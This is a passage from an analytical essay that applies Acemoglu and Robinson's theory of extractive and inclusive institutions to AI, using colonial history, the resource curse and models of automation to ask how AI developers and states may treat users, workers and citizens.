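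Making developers pay can favour large, established companies. A company of Anthropic's size can survive a $1.5 billion settlement, but Ross was a start-up, and it lost in court to an established company. If every developer had to negotiate separately for millions of works, few new ones could enter the market. Hazra and colleagues recommend collective licensing, in which one body sells the rights to many works and shares out the royalties, much as already happens with music on the radio. Small developers could then buy the same licence as large ones, if they could afford the standard rate.

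### Data annotators in Kenya

Annotators label examples and rate models' answers so that developers can train on the results. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help build a safety filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said had to cover all its costs, not only wages. Some workers described lasting distress.

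The annotators' pay was close to the local going rate, since the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. In the Peruvian *mita*, by contrast, men who couldn't refuse worked for far less than the ordinary wage. Pay far below what people could earn nearby suggests that someone is forcing them to work. In Nairobi, other jobs paid badly too, and the annotators would have had less money without this work, so low pay alone doesn't make the arrangement extractive. It may still have been unfair, since the three contracts were worth only about $200,000 in all and OpenAI could easily have paid more.

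Some rules in this kind of work can still be extractive. If a client is allowed to reject finished labels without paying and still keep them, it gets labour for free. Consent also means little if an employer hides how disturbing the material is until workers have signed, or blacklists anyone who complains.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao includes annotation in a larger comparison between AI companies and colonial empires. The empires seized resources that weren't theirs, exploited the labour of the people they ruled, and justified this as progress. Hao argues that AI companies do much the same with the work of writers and artists, with poorly paid annotators, and with the land, energy and water that data centres need. She accepts that the companies don't use the empires' open violence. This is a significant concession, because violence was what stopped the Congolese from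 refusing to work.

Her reporting on Venezuela is harder to dismiss. People there took up annotation work while their economy was collapsing, and they had so few other ways to earn that they could hardly refuse whatever the platforms offered. The platforms took advantage of the collapse but didn't cause it, which is a serious charge but a different one from the charge against Leopold. The comparison with empire fits training data better, because the people who owned the work used for training often had no chance to refuse.

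### Private models and dominant firms

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. This is exclusion rather than extraction, because nobody loses anything they had before. Releasing a model only to selected customers is a milder form of exclusion. The people left out can miss large benefits if the model could have helped them find a drug or run a business. But exclusion can be justified if the model would help criminals break into hospital computers.

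A developer with a better private model may take customers from less productive competitors. This is ordinary competition, which inclusive institutions allow and even encourage. But if the developer persuaded the government to forbid anyone else to build such a model, and then charged them for access, the ban would be an extractive rule that benefits the developer.

When rivals are free to challenge a dominant firm, the market is concentrated and the firm may earn monopoly rent. In his 2011 lecture slides, Acemoglu describes inclusive economic institutions as "open to relatively free entry of new businesses". A firm that wins customers under such rules is not extracting from them, even if it has most of the market and makes large profits.

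Training a frontier model costs so much that a company may be allowed to compete but unable to. That cost alone doesn't make the dominant firm extractive, because it isn't a rule. Exclusive contracts for chips are rules, as are clauses that forbid customers to train competing models on a developer's outputs. Such a clause can protect an investment from copying, but it can also keep out rivals who would bring down prices. It does little harm while customers can choose among several developers, but if only one remained, the clause could help it charge everyone more indefinitely.

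### Lost jobs, a critical juncture and Johnson's warning

Some published uses of the distinction are really about jobs. Hazra and colleagues cite a finding that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared, and those for image-making by 17 percent after image generators appeared. They argue that the gains go to owners while skilled workers lose bargaining power. This differs from colonial extraction because an employer who automates a job stops buying labour, whereas the Spanish crown forced people to supply it. Calling this "not extractive" doesn't mean the harm is small, since a worker can lose more from being replaced than from a one-sided contract.

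Hazra and colleagues also accuse the companies of rent-seeking, which means using political influence to gain income at others' expense. This charge fits the theory better because lobbying aims to change the rules. Hazra and colleagues mention lobbying, subsidies and national security contracts, but don't show which rules changed as a result, or at whose expense.

Acemoglu is more cautious than some who cite him. He writes that AI "can even be interpreted as a critical juncture", his and Robinson's term for a period of disruption like the onset of colonialism. In his Nobel lecture he illustrates the possible outcomes with a curve that shows how well off two groups can be at the same time, with owners, managers and highly skilled workers in one group and less educated workers in the other. When employers gain bargaining power, society moves along the curve and the first group gains at the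 second's expense. New technology can move the curve itself. AI that makes workers more productive could push it outwards and spread the gains more evenly. If companies automate work that people still do better, the curve moves inwards and most workers lose heavily.

Acemoglu's argument does not imply that AI, or the law around it, is already extractive. He also gives no test for recognising a critical juncture while it is happening, so this part of his argument is hard to check against the events of 2025 and 2026.

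Johnson goes further in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (Edwards 2025), an interview for the IMF's magazine. He worries that AI could tilt institutions towards being "relatively or even extremely extractive", with a few people getting all the income and power while everyone else falls back. The magazine's summary refers to the "extractive nature" of today's Big Tech, but Johnson applies the word to institutions and to a possible future. He also fears that widening inequality will feed populist anger, when digital technology has already made it harder for citizens to debate and find common ground.

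Johnson estimates that 95 percent of spending on AI development is in the United States, 3 percent in Europe and 2 percent in the rest of the world, excluding China because its spending is unknown. These figures show that spending is concentrated, but to show that it is extractive, he would need evidence that American rules take something from other countries or prevent them from catching up. Johnson himself says that catching up is possible but rare, citing the United States in the nineteenth century and China since the 1980s.

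## Why some colonial rulers shared power, and what that predicts for AI

Some colonies developed inclusive institutions because their rulers failed to impose extractive ones, not because those rulers were kinder. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu writes that colonial powers wanted to treat poor European settlers much as they treated Native workers in South America, and tried to do so even in what became the United States and Australia. They failed because settlers could move away to open land, because the authorities would not use as much force against Europeans, and because settlers demanded a political voice. If he is right, the best guide to how an AI developer will treat people is whether it needs them and whether they can refuse its terms.

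### How coercion failed in Virginia

The Virginia Company, which founded Jamestown in 1607, started with much the same plan as the Spanish conquerors of Peru. According to a lecture on *Why Nations Fail* that the Cato Institute published, it hoped to find gold and make the local people work. But few people lived nearby, and those who did moved around and refused to grow food for the English, who starved.

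The company then tried to coerce its own settlers. It brought over poor English people as indentured servants, who owed it years of work, and imposed the death penalty for running away to live with the Indigenous population, stealing an ear of corn, or selling the colony's goods to a ship's captain for private gain. Settlers kept running away and trading anyway. In 1618 the company gave up and offered them land, but a land grant meant little in a place where officials could execute people for stealing corn. The company added an assembly in 1619, which gave the settlers enough political power to make the offer believable.

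This version may understate the role of ideals. By 1617 colonists were complaining that the acting governor, Samuel Argall, was forcing them to grow tobacco for his own profit. According to the history website Bunk, idealistic shareholders led by the politician Edwin Sandys then took over the company and sent a new governor with orders for reform. Zócalo Public Square's *How Jamestown Abandoned a Utopian Vision and Embraced Slavery* adds that the surveyors of 1619 were mostly marking out common land, not private estates, and that wealthy investors overthrew the reformers' charter that year. So the reformers' intentions probably mattered, but they were a weak safeguard.

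Kenya and Ghana make a cleaner comparison because Britain ruled both. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who found that the colonial government held down the price of cocoa, Ghana's main crop, but supported the prices that commercial cereal farmers received in Kenya. Many of Kenya's commercial farmers were European settlers, who put considerable pressure on the government. Spain limited migration to its American colonies, partly to keep control of the colonists.

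Open land and political pressure might not have protected the settlers if the authorities had been willing to treat them as brutally as they treated Indigenous people. Even in Australia, where officials regarded convicts as second-class citizens, they considered open violence against former convicts unacceptable.

### Land that belonged to someone else

The land that gave settlers their bargaining power usually belonged to other people. Virginia's colonists divided up land they had seized from the Powhatan, and the colony later adopted slavery. *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) describes the inclusive colonial systems as built "for the long-term benefit of European settlers".

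In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the historical and present lands of tribes in the contiguous United States. Tribes lost 98.9 percent of their land if shared territory is counted once for each tribe that used it, and 93.9 percent if it is counted only once. About 42 percent of the tribes have no officially recognised land today, and the rest have an average of 2.6 percent of their former area. The inclusion of settlers depended on this dispossession, because the colonies attracted and kept settlers by giving them land.

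Good terms for AI users can likewise coexist with losses for other people, such as the authors of books used in training.

### When a ruler gives way

People need more than the ability to leave to win concessions from a government. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) examines when a government will return something it has taken from a citizen. What it took is worth 1. The citizen can accept the loss, which leaves her with 0, or leave, which is worth E to her. She can also protest, at a cost of c, and if the government ignores her, she can then stay or leave.

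Keeping her is worth L to the government. If it gives back what it took, it ends up with L. If it ignores her, it ends up with 1 if she leaves and 1 + L if she stays. It therefore gives back what it took only if she would otherwise leave (E is above 0) and keeping her is worth more than what it took (L is above 1). The table shows four cases in which protesting lowers her payoff by 0.2.

| Value of leaving (E) | Value of keeping her (L) | What the citizen does | What the government ends up with |
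|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Protests and gets back what she lost | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | Stays and accepts the loss | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Leaves, because protest would fail | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Leaves, because even a successful protest would be worth only 0.8 | 1 |

Virginia's settlers resemble the citizen who protests and wins. The men drafted for the silver mines of Potosí were also valuable to their rulers, but most had no good way to leave, so the Spanish crown could keep both their labour and what it took from them. The last row shows how people can benefit from an easy exit without ever complaining. The government would have had 1.5 if it had taken nothing, so it does better to take nothing if it foresees that the citizen would otherwise leave.

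Rulers who do not need people can treat them worse than rulers who exploit them. In the Banda Islands, in present-day Indonesia, the Dutch wanted nutmeg and mace but could not easily force the islanders to work on plantations or stop them trading with other merchants, so they decided to wipe out the population and bring in other workers.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that labour scarcity can help or hurt workers. It can make forced labour more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, or reduce coercion by giving them better alternatives. In the Caribbean, colonists used enslaved Africans to replace the Indigenous workers who had died.

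The powerful can also use the law to make leaving harder. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler studied 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In their model, planters lobby the government to evict and jail small farmers living on land they don't own, which leaves people with fewer alternatives to plantation work. Colonists in South Africa took land from increasingly successful Black farmers partly for the same reason. A test of bargaining power in AI therefore has to include both the number of competitors and the rules that make leaving easy or hard.

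### Who has bargaining power over developers

Many chatbot users can leave almost as easily as the citizen in the last row. In a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 2.9 percent of consumers were paying for at least one of the services in April 2026 (Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. Some of those who cancel may stop paying for AI altogether, so this figure may overstate how many move to a competitor. ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in 2026 as more consumers chose Google's Gemini (Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Of 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 percent used at least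 two assistants, though the respondents were unusually interested in technology.

Businesses switch models less readily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. A company that has carefully tested a model and built it into its systems has to repeat much of that work to change supplier. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that such customers probably switch more slowly than app developers.

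Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can switch between models fairly easily, show that a lower price often isn't enough to make buyers switch. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of its traffic. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage), while open-weight models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats this as evidence of switching costs, such as the chat history that users lose when they move. But switching costs should be low on OpenRouter, so many buyers were probably paying for better performance. The paper also mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's cheaper models.

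A colony that depended on settlers' work had to take them seriously, and those settlers could also leave. The comparison with AI is weaker because the users developers most need are often not the ones who can easily leave. *State of AI* (2026) found that hobbyists move quickly to cheaper models, while businesses with critical tasks keep paying high prices. The customers who bring in the most money may therefore be the least able to leave, and a free user who leaves costs the developer very little. Free users still have some collective value, since they attract investors and may become subscribers.

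Settlers who ran away could also live without the company, at least for a time. Most people who leave one chatbot switch to another company's, so they have little protection if all the companies adopt similar terms. Open-weight models are more like open land because people can run them without the developer's permission. They may also help people who never use them, since a credible, cheap alternative can limit what closed developers charge.

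Virginia's settlers got both land and an assembly because they had to live under the colony's government if they stayed. Users who can easily leave an AI developer have little reason to campaign for a say in how it is run, so AI users are more likely to get lower prices than voting rights.

Skilled staff have much more leverage over developers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. California law adds to this leverage by voiding most noncompete agreements. But OpenAI's employees won nothing for users or the public, just as the settlers' rights did little for the Powhatan. Skilled staff would lose leverage if AI took over much of their work.

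Citizens of democracies already have the vote that the settlers demanded, so they don't have to threaten to leave. They can elect governments that tax developers, break them up or forbid particular terms. Acemoglu's example is the United States around 1900, when a few companies such as Standard Oil dominated their industries and were gaining political power. Voters and reformers responded with antitrust laws and a federal income tax. In medieval Venice, by contrast, a few rich families used their wealth to monopolise politics.

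This kind of power is unevenly spread. The United States can regulate the developers based there, and a large foreign market can set conditions for entry. If a small country imposes a costly rule, the developer may be the one that can credibly threaten to leave. Foreign users also have no vote in the country that regulates the developer. This inequality is the nearest equivalent, though a loose one, to the unequal treatment of settlers and Indigenous people.

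### Four predictions and their rivals

If the colonial pattern applies to AI, we should expect developers to offer wide access to a capability when mass use is profitable and users can switch to a competitor. Economies of scale are a simpler explanation for wide access. A model costs the same to train however many people use it, so even a monopolist has reason to spread that cost over many customers. Both explanations therefore predict cheap, popular chatbots.

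The prices that one company charges different customers for the same model could show whether only scale matters or bargaining power does too. If only scale matters, customers who can leave should get no better terms than equally large customers who can't. If bargaining power matters, a new rival should lead the company to cut prices mainly for the customers it might lose. An economic model in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts this pattern. When a cheap open-weight rival appears, the established company does best by lowering prices for its mid-range users, while those who value AI most stay with its premium models.

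The timing of price cuts is weaker evidence. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that around May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of the decline. The statistical test behind that date can detect a change in the trend but not its cause. Prices for flagship models showed no clear downward trend, so users of the most capable models may have gained much less from competition.

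Owners are likely to restrict access to an AI capability that would be worth less to them if others had it too. An AI that finds profitable trades earns less when competitors also run it, and a model that speeds up AI research could help a rival overtake its owner. Rulers have restricted technology for similar reasons. Habsburg officials feared that railways and factories would cause political unrest. Friedrich von Gentz, a senior official, did not want the masses to become well off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

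Developers may restrict a model to protect their advantage or because they fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse it. One way to distinguish these motives is to see what a developer does with a capability that is commercially valuable but nearly harmless, such as designing more efficient chips. A developer worried only about misuse would sell it widely, while one protecting its advantage would keep it. Denying a competitor access to a restricted model would also suggest the developer is protecting its advantage if the competitor has good security and a harmless purpose. The release date is weaker evidence, because once a rival offers an equally dangerous model, a developer that withholds its own does less to protect either the public or its profits.

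Developers will probably offer worse terms as they depend less on outsiders. They could raise prices, lower usage limits or claim broader rights over customers' data. A developer that earns most of its income from a few large clients, or from businesses it runs with its own models, has less to lose when ordinary users leave. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to poorer countries. It argues that colonial rulers needed people's labour, whereas highly capable AI could exclude much of the Global South instead of exploiting it. Local elites with capital and foreign connections would probably keep their access.

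Rivalry between states could also worsen the terms customers get. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset may make developers cut off foreign customers they would otherwise serve. If rivalry is the cause, customers in rival states are likely to lose access while those at home and in allied countries keep it. If the cause is that developers need people less, terms are likely to get worse for domestic customers too, starting with those who bring in the least revenue. A temporary shortage of compute could look much the same, but those limits are likely to ease when new data centres open.

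Countries with broader institutions should obtain and use more AI because, as with the spread of industry, people outside the elite need enforceable contracts and the freedom to start businesses. Acemoglu estimates that, among former colonies, a one-point improvement on the World Bank's rule-of-law index multiplies the advanced-technology share of a country's exports by about 2.3. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the estimate relies on the disputed settler mortality data and a country can export many electronic goods by assembling them for foreign companies without using much new technology itself.

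National income and infrastructure could also explain why some countries use AI more than others. Rich countries can afford chips and subscriptions, and they usually have reliable electricity, fast internet and well-educated workers. They also tend to have better institutions, so ranking countries by AI use can't separate the explanations. It would be better to compare countries with similar incomes and infrastructure but different institutions. Even this could understate the effect of institutions, since they may be part of the reason a country is rich.

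The result also depends on how institutions are measured. The United Arab Emirates is rich, well connected and scores fairly well on the rule of law, but its people cannot vote out their rulers. Heavy AI use there would be evidence that a country can adopt AI without broad political rights, but not that it can do so without enforceable contracts. Changes within a country would be more informative than its overall level of use. If a government opened its telecoms market or business licensing to newcomers, and AI use then grew faster than in neighbours with similar incomes, national wealth could not easily explain the difference.

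## What happens to the limit on extraction when labour is not needed

Even a selfish ruler has a reason not to take everything his people earn. People who keep little of what they produce work less, hide part of the harvest or run away, so the ruler gets a large share of a small output. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu describes this limit with a small mathematical model, which also helps to show what happens to the limit when machines do most of the work.

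### What an elite gains by taking half of wages

In the model, a rich elite owns all the capital and workers own only their labour. Markets pay a share α of output to capital and the rest to labour. The elite then takes a fraction μ of wages through monopoly, coercion or the violation of property rights. Workers respond by putting in less effort, which can also mean learning fewer skills or leaving the formal economy. The parameter φ measures how steeply the cost of effort rises as people work harder. When φ is high, lower pay reduces effort only slightly, so the elite can take more.

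If technology and the capital stock stay the same, output is proportional to

(1 − μ)^((1 − α)/(α + φ))

The elite's income is its capital income plus what it takes from wages, or output multiplied by α + μ(1 − α). This income is highest when μ = φ/(1 + φ), whatever the value of α. If φ is 1, the elite does best by taking half of wages.

Suppose capital earns a third of output, a common estimate for modern economies. Compared with taking nothing, the elite becomes 41 percent richer by taking half of wages, but only 16 percent richer by taking 80 percent, and about 11 percent poorer by taking 90 percent. Elites sometimes take too much because an elite that nobody can restrain cannot make a believable promise to stop at half. People who expect it to take more will work less and invest less from the start.

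The figures below are calculated from the lecture's equations with φ = 1 and do not appear in the lecture. Each row compares an elite that takes half of wages with one that takes nothing, at the same α.

| Capital's share of output (α) | Output | Elite's income | Workers' take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −29% | +41% | −65% |
| 0.6 | −16% | +12% | −58% |
| 0.9 | −4% | +2% | −52% |

In the middle row, for example, the exponent is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, and 0.5^0.25 is about 0.84, so output falls by 16 percent. The elite's share of output rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Its income therefore rises from 0.6 to about 0.67 (0.8 × 0.84) of the original output, an increase of 12 percent.

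As labour matters less, extraction does less damage to output but also brings the elite less. Workers lose more than half their pay in every row, but in the last row the elite gains almost nothing from their loss. An elite in a highly automated economy therefore has little reason to force people to work. It has equally little reason to pay for their schools or hospitals, because healthier and more skilled workers would barely raise its income, so the danger shifts from coerced work to exclusion.

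The calculation probably understates how dispensable people could become. In the lecture's model, even with α at 0.9, output would drop to zero if nobody worked, so a general strike would still ruin the elite. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do everything that growth depends on. Output then depends on the sum of human and machine work rather than their product. In the simplest version of the model, if computers supply 99 times as much work as people do, a general strike cuts output by 1 percent.

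Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because computing power is still scarce, so it is worth paying workers who save some of it. On average, wages are higher than before such AI existed. But they can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, so as computing power grows, labour's share of total income approaches zero. People could earn more than they do today and still have almost no bargaining power.

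### Cheap labour in South Africa, empty islands in Banda

In the second half of the nineteenth century, successful Black farmers in South Africa were gaining independence from tribal obligations and taking up new commercial opportunities. British and Dutch colonists took land from them, partly because they resented this and disliked the competition for their own crops. Above all, the colonists wanted cheap labour for European farms and mines. Prosperous farmers would not supply it, so impoverishing them became explicit policy.

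The colonists were cruel because they needed labour, but this need also limited how cruel they could be. They wanted people poor enough to accept low wages, but alive and able to work.

The people of the Banda Islands, whom the Dutch wiped out, had no such protection. The islanders lived in small self-governing city-states, and the Dutch doubted they could control the islands or monopolise the spice trade while those states existed. Acemoglu describes the decision to destroy the population as economically inefficient as well as murderous.

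Banda is an imperfect example of an economy without labour, because the Dutch still needed workers and brought in others. But the islanders themselves were replaceable, and they lived on valuable land.

Banda is a warning that people whose work nobody needs may face more than exclusion, because they may still own land, water or rights to electricity that somebody else wants. The lecture's model leaves this out because its workers own nothing but their labour. In a country with working courts, the law protects such property whether or not its owner has a job, but the law might change once powerful people no longer need the rest of the population.

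### When classes stop needing each other

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the limit on extraction might not hold, because the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's work and AI could end this dependence. A feudal lord specialised in violence. He needed peasants to grow his food, as well as a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to protect them in return. Factory owners needed healthy, literate workers and feared strikes and revolution. In Carvalho's account, these needs and fears helped persuade European elites to accept wider voting rights and the welfare state.

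If AI and robots did the work, a strike would no longer stop production. Governments could also use AI surveillance to suppress protest. Carvalho concludes that elites would then have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and might dismantle public education and pensions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

He also argues that mutual dependence could end without a monopoly. Even if human-level AI were cheap to build and many companies offered it, owners of capital would have little use for workers. If he is right, competition between developers would protect people as customers but not as employees. An open-weight model can free a user from a particular company's terms, but it doesn't give an unemployed person a way to live, as the open land in Virginia did.

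Carvalho expects people to become easier to replace partly through their own choices. A student who sees AI outperform most programmers has less reason to learn programming, so the next generation of programmers will be weaker and employers will have more reason to use AI. This decline in learning resembles the fall in effort in Acemoglu's model, but it is caused by competition from machines rather than by extraction.

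His argument about taxes is less convincing. He imagines a family that owns a car factory and now pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. The family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. He writes that with no sales or wages, there would be no transactions to tax. But governments can tax land and machines whether or not the owner sells anything, as they already do with houses. The family could avoid such taxes only if the government were too weak to collect them or chose not to.

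### AI as a kind of oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from a natural resource rather than from taxing its people. Such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

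Part of the explanation is where the government gets its money. A government that taxes wages collects more when its people become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A government that sells oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* connects this with colonial history. Spain's American colonies at first seemed more valuable than England's because they had gold and sugar, but a government that controls minerals has less need to foster democracy or private business.

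Drago and Laine expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies to behave like one funded by oil. For example, parents may always prefer human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for them, since the children would never become productive taxpayers. Drago and Laine think AI could also be worse than oil. An oil industry needs some workers, and oil eventually runs out or loses its market, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries. AI that could do every job would need no workers, and it would not run out or lose its market.

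Drago and Laine add that rivalry between countries could push even well-meaning governments in this direction, because a government that spent its AI revenue on its people could fall behind one that spent it on better AI. They take a historical example from a study of technology and state power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and it dominated. When iron made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary people, power became less concentrated and inequality fell. The example supports a modest version of their claim, that military need can change how rulers treat people. They also say that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain.

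### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet in 2024 an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine cite the country to illustrate the effects of the resource curse. But it also suffered Leopold's forced labour, Belgian rule, Mobutu's dictatorship and two major wars, so it is almost impossible to tell how much of its poverty comes from the minerals.

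Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each from that decade onwards. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

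Neither ruler depended on taxing his people's work, yet one paid for hospitals. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. An autocrat with good reason to fear a revolt may spend generously to prevent one. Some accounts of the resource curse miss this variation. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, groups Oman with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is hard to reconcile with Oman's low child mortality.

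Drago and Laine reply that welfare built on fear is unstable, because a ruler who feels safer can withdraw it. They also expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts much harder. This is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the danger would then come more from people losing the power to threaten the government than from their labour not being needed. An autocracy with good surveillance could neglect its people even while it depended on their work.

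They also suggest watching where governments get their revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia and 30 percent in Norway, while mining supplies about a third in the Congo. A large rise in the OECD figure would mean that governments depended more on companies, but not necessarily that they were neglecting their citizens. Norway and the Congo get almost the same share of revenue from natural resources, yet they treat their people very differently.

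### What Norway had before it found oil

Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, or nearly 4 million kroner for every Norwegian, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It is the largest fund of its kind in the world, with more than $2 trillion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Norwegians could benefit from the oil industry without supplying much of its labour because they owned the proceeds through a government they could vote out.

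Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway escape the resource curse. The country was a stable democracy with honest officials and an independent press before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. In reply, Drago and Laine cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that dependence on a resource strongly shapes a state unless the state was already well developed. They also cited Peru, which earned a fortune in the nineteenth century from guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser. The government abolished taxes, borrowed heavily and never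 built a modern tax system. One tax, abolished in 1855, had fallen mainly on the poor, so ordinary Peruvians gained something at first. But the government no longer needed much contact with them, and a British observer complained that it treated a temporary income as permanent.

The objection is fair about the Congo, but the order of events in Norway and Peru does fit the colonial theory. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that good institutions tend to last because the work of building them has already been done. Like Norway, today's rich democracies had good institutions before the new source of wealth appeared, so they are less likely to follow Equatorial Guinea than Drago and Laine's more general warnings suggest.

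Norway is still an imperfect guide to AI. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the government needs and taxes their labour. Norway's success shows that a democracy can manage a rich resource, but it doesn't show that a democracy would survive if nobody's labour mattered. Norway's oil fields were also under its own seabed, where no company could move them, whereas an AI company can move its intellectual property to a country with lower taxes and charge its foreign branches for using it. Carvalho expects this to leave other governments with little profit to tax. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they are more like countries that import oil than like Norway.

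### Whether votes can replace the power to strike

People who do not work can be politically powerful. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30 percent in 1967 to 13 percent in 2000, and a study that Carvalho cites attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. Retired people produce very little for employers and cannot go on strike, but they vote. Carvalho treats it as obvious that ending Social Security would have severe political consequences. This counts against his claim that elites would stop supporting people whose labour they didn't need.

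Pensions are an imperfect example. Workers support them partly because they expect to retire, and pensioners feel entitled to benefits because they paid into the system. A generation that had never worked could not say it had paid in. Pensions also come mostly from taxes on other people's wages, which would shrink if machines did the work, so the money would have to come from capital instead.

There is no technical obstacle to redistributing income. In Acemoglu's model, a fixed payment from rich to poor does not reduce output, because it doesn't change what anybody gains by working or investing. Real taxes are more complicated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways in which an AI tax could fund support for workers who lose out, but warns that companies could move to places with lower taxes or lobby to weaken the law. Lobbying by the owners of AI is likely to be more effective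 if they have more income and influence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, considers a future where AIs control much of the economy. It offers the partial reassurance that humans could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true as long as elections are fair and governments can enforce their laws. The reassurance is much stronger for Norwegians than for people in an autocracy, who may have had only their labour to bargain with.

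Public ownership of capital may protect people for longer than a yearly payment, since a government can cancel a payment in its next budget. Norway's fund is one model, although a hostile government could also raid a fund. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a tax on AI services with rebates, and separately considers giving people economic leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labour. The second idea is closer to what Carvalho thinks AI would take away. People who received only money would depend on whoever pays it and would lack the leverage to object when the payments stop.

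### How close labour is to being unnecessary

Acemoglu's own model gives a reason to doubt that production will ever do without people. Both output and the elite's income are highest when capital's share, α, is below 1, so in the model even a selfish elite would not want full automation. If α is very close to 1, workers earn so little that they hardly participate, and the economy wastes their useful labour.

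The best value of α can be below 1 and still very close to it, which makes this result less reassuring than it sounds. Acemoglu gives a formula for the best value when productivity does not depend on α. With φ = 1, one unit of capital per worker and no extraction, output peaks when α is about 0.34. If capital per worker grows a hundredfold, the peak moves to about 0.97. The proof also assumes that productivity doesn't rise infinitely steeply as α approaches 1, and a machine that could do every job better than any person might break that assumption.

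The same formula suggests that extraction encourages automation. With one unit of capital per worker, taking half of wages raises the output-maximising α from about 0.34 to 0.49. People who lose half their pay work less, so output is higher when production relies more on capital, and the elite can end up needing workers less.

Labour might also stay valuable because customers want a human to do the work. They might, for example, prefer a concert by human musicians to a perfect imitation by robots. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) concludes that this probably won't keep labour's share of income high. It shows that even a mild preference of this kind could do so, since machine-made goods would become plentiful while human performances stayed scarce. But land and other natural resources would stay scarce too, and going to a concert would mean giving up time for extraordinary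 machine-made entertainment. Even if labour's share stayed high, most of the money might go to a few stars.

Full automation has not arrived. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews policies for a transition from an economy where AI still has modest effects to one where machines do all essential work. In a 2023 survey that Forethought cites, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. Much of the recent progress in AI came after that survey, so the date is a poor guide to their current views.

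For now, governments depend heavily on workers, most of whom can withhold their labour as well as vote. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway's history supports acting early, since its voters controlled the government before the oil money arrived.

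## Who has computing power and who can use frontier models

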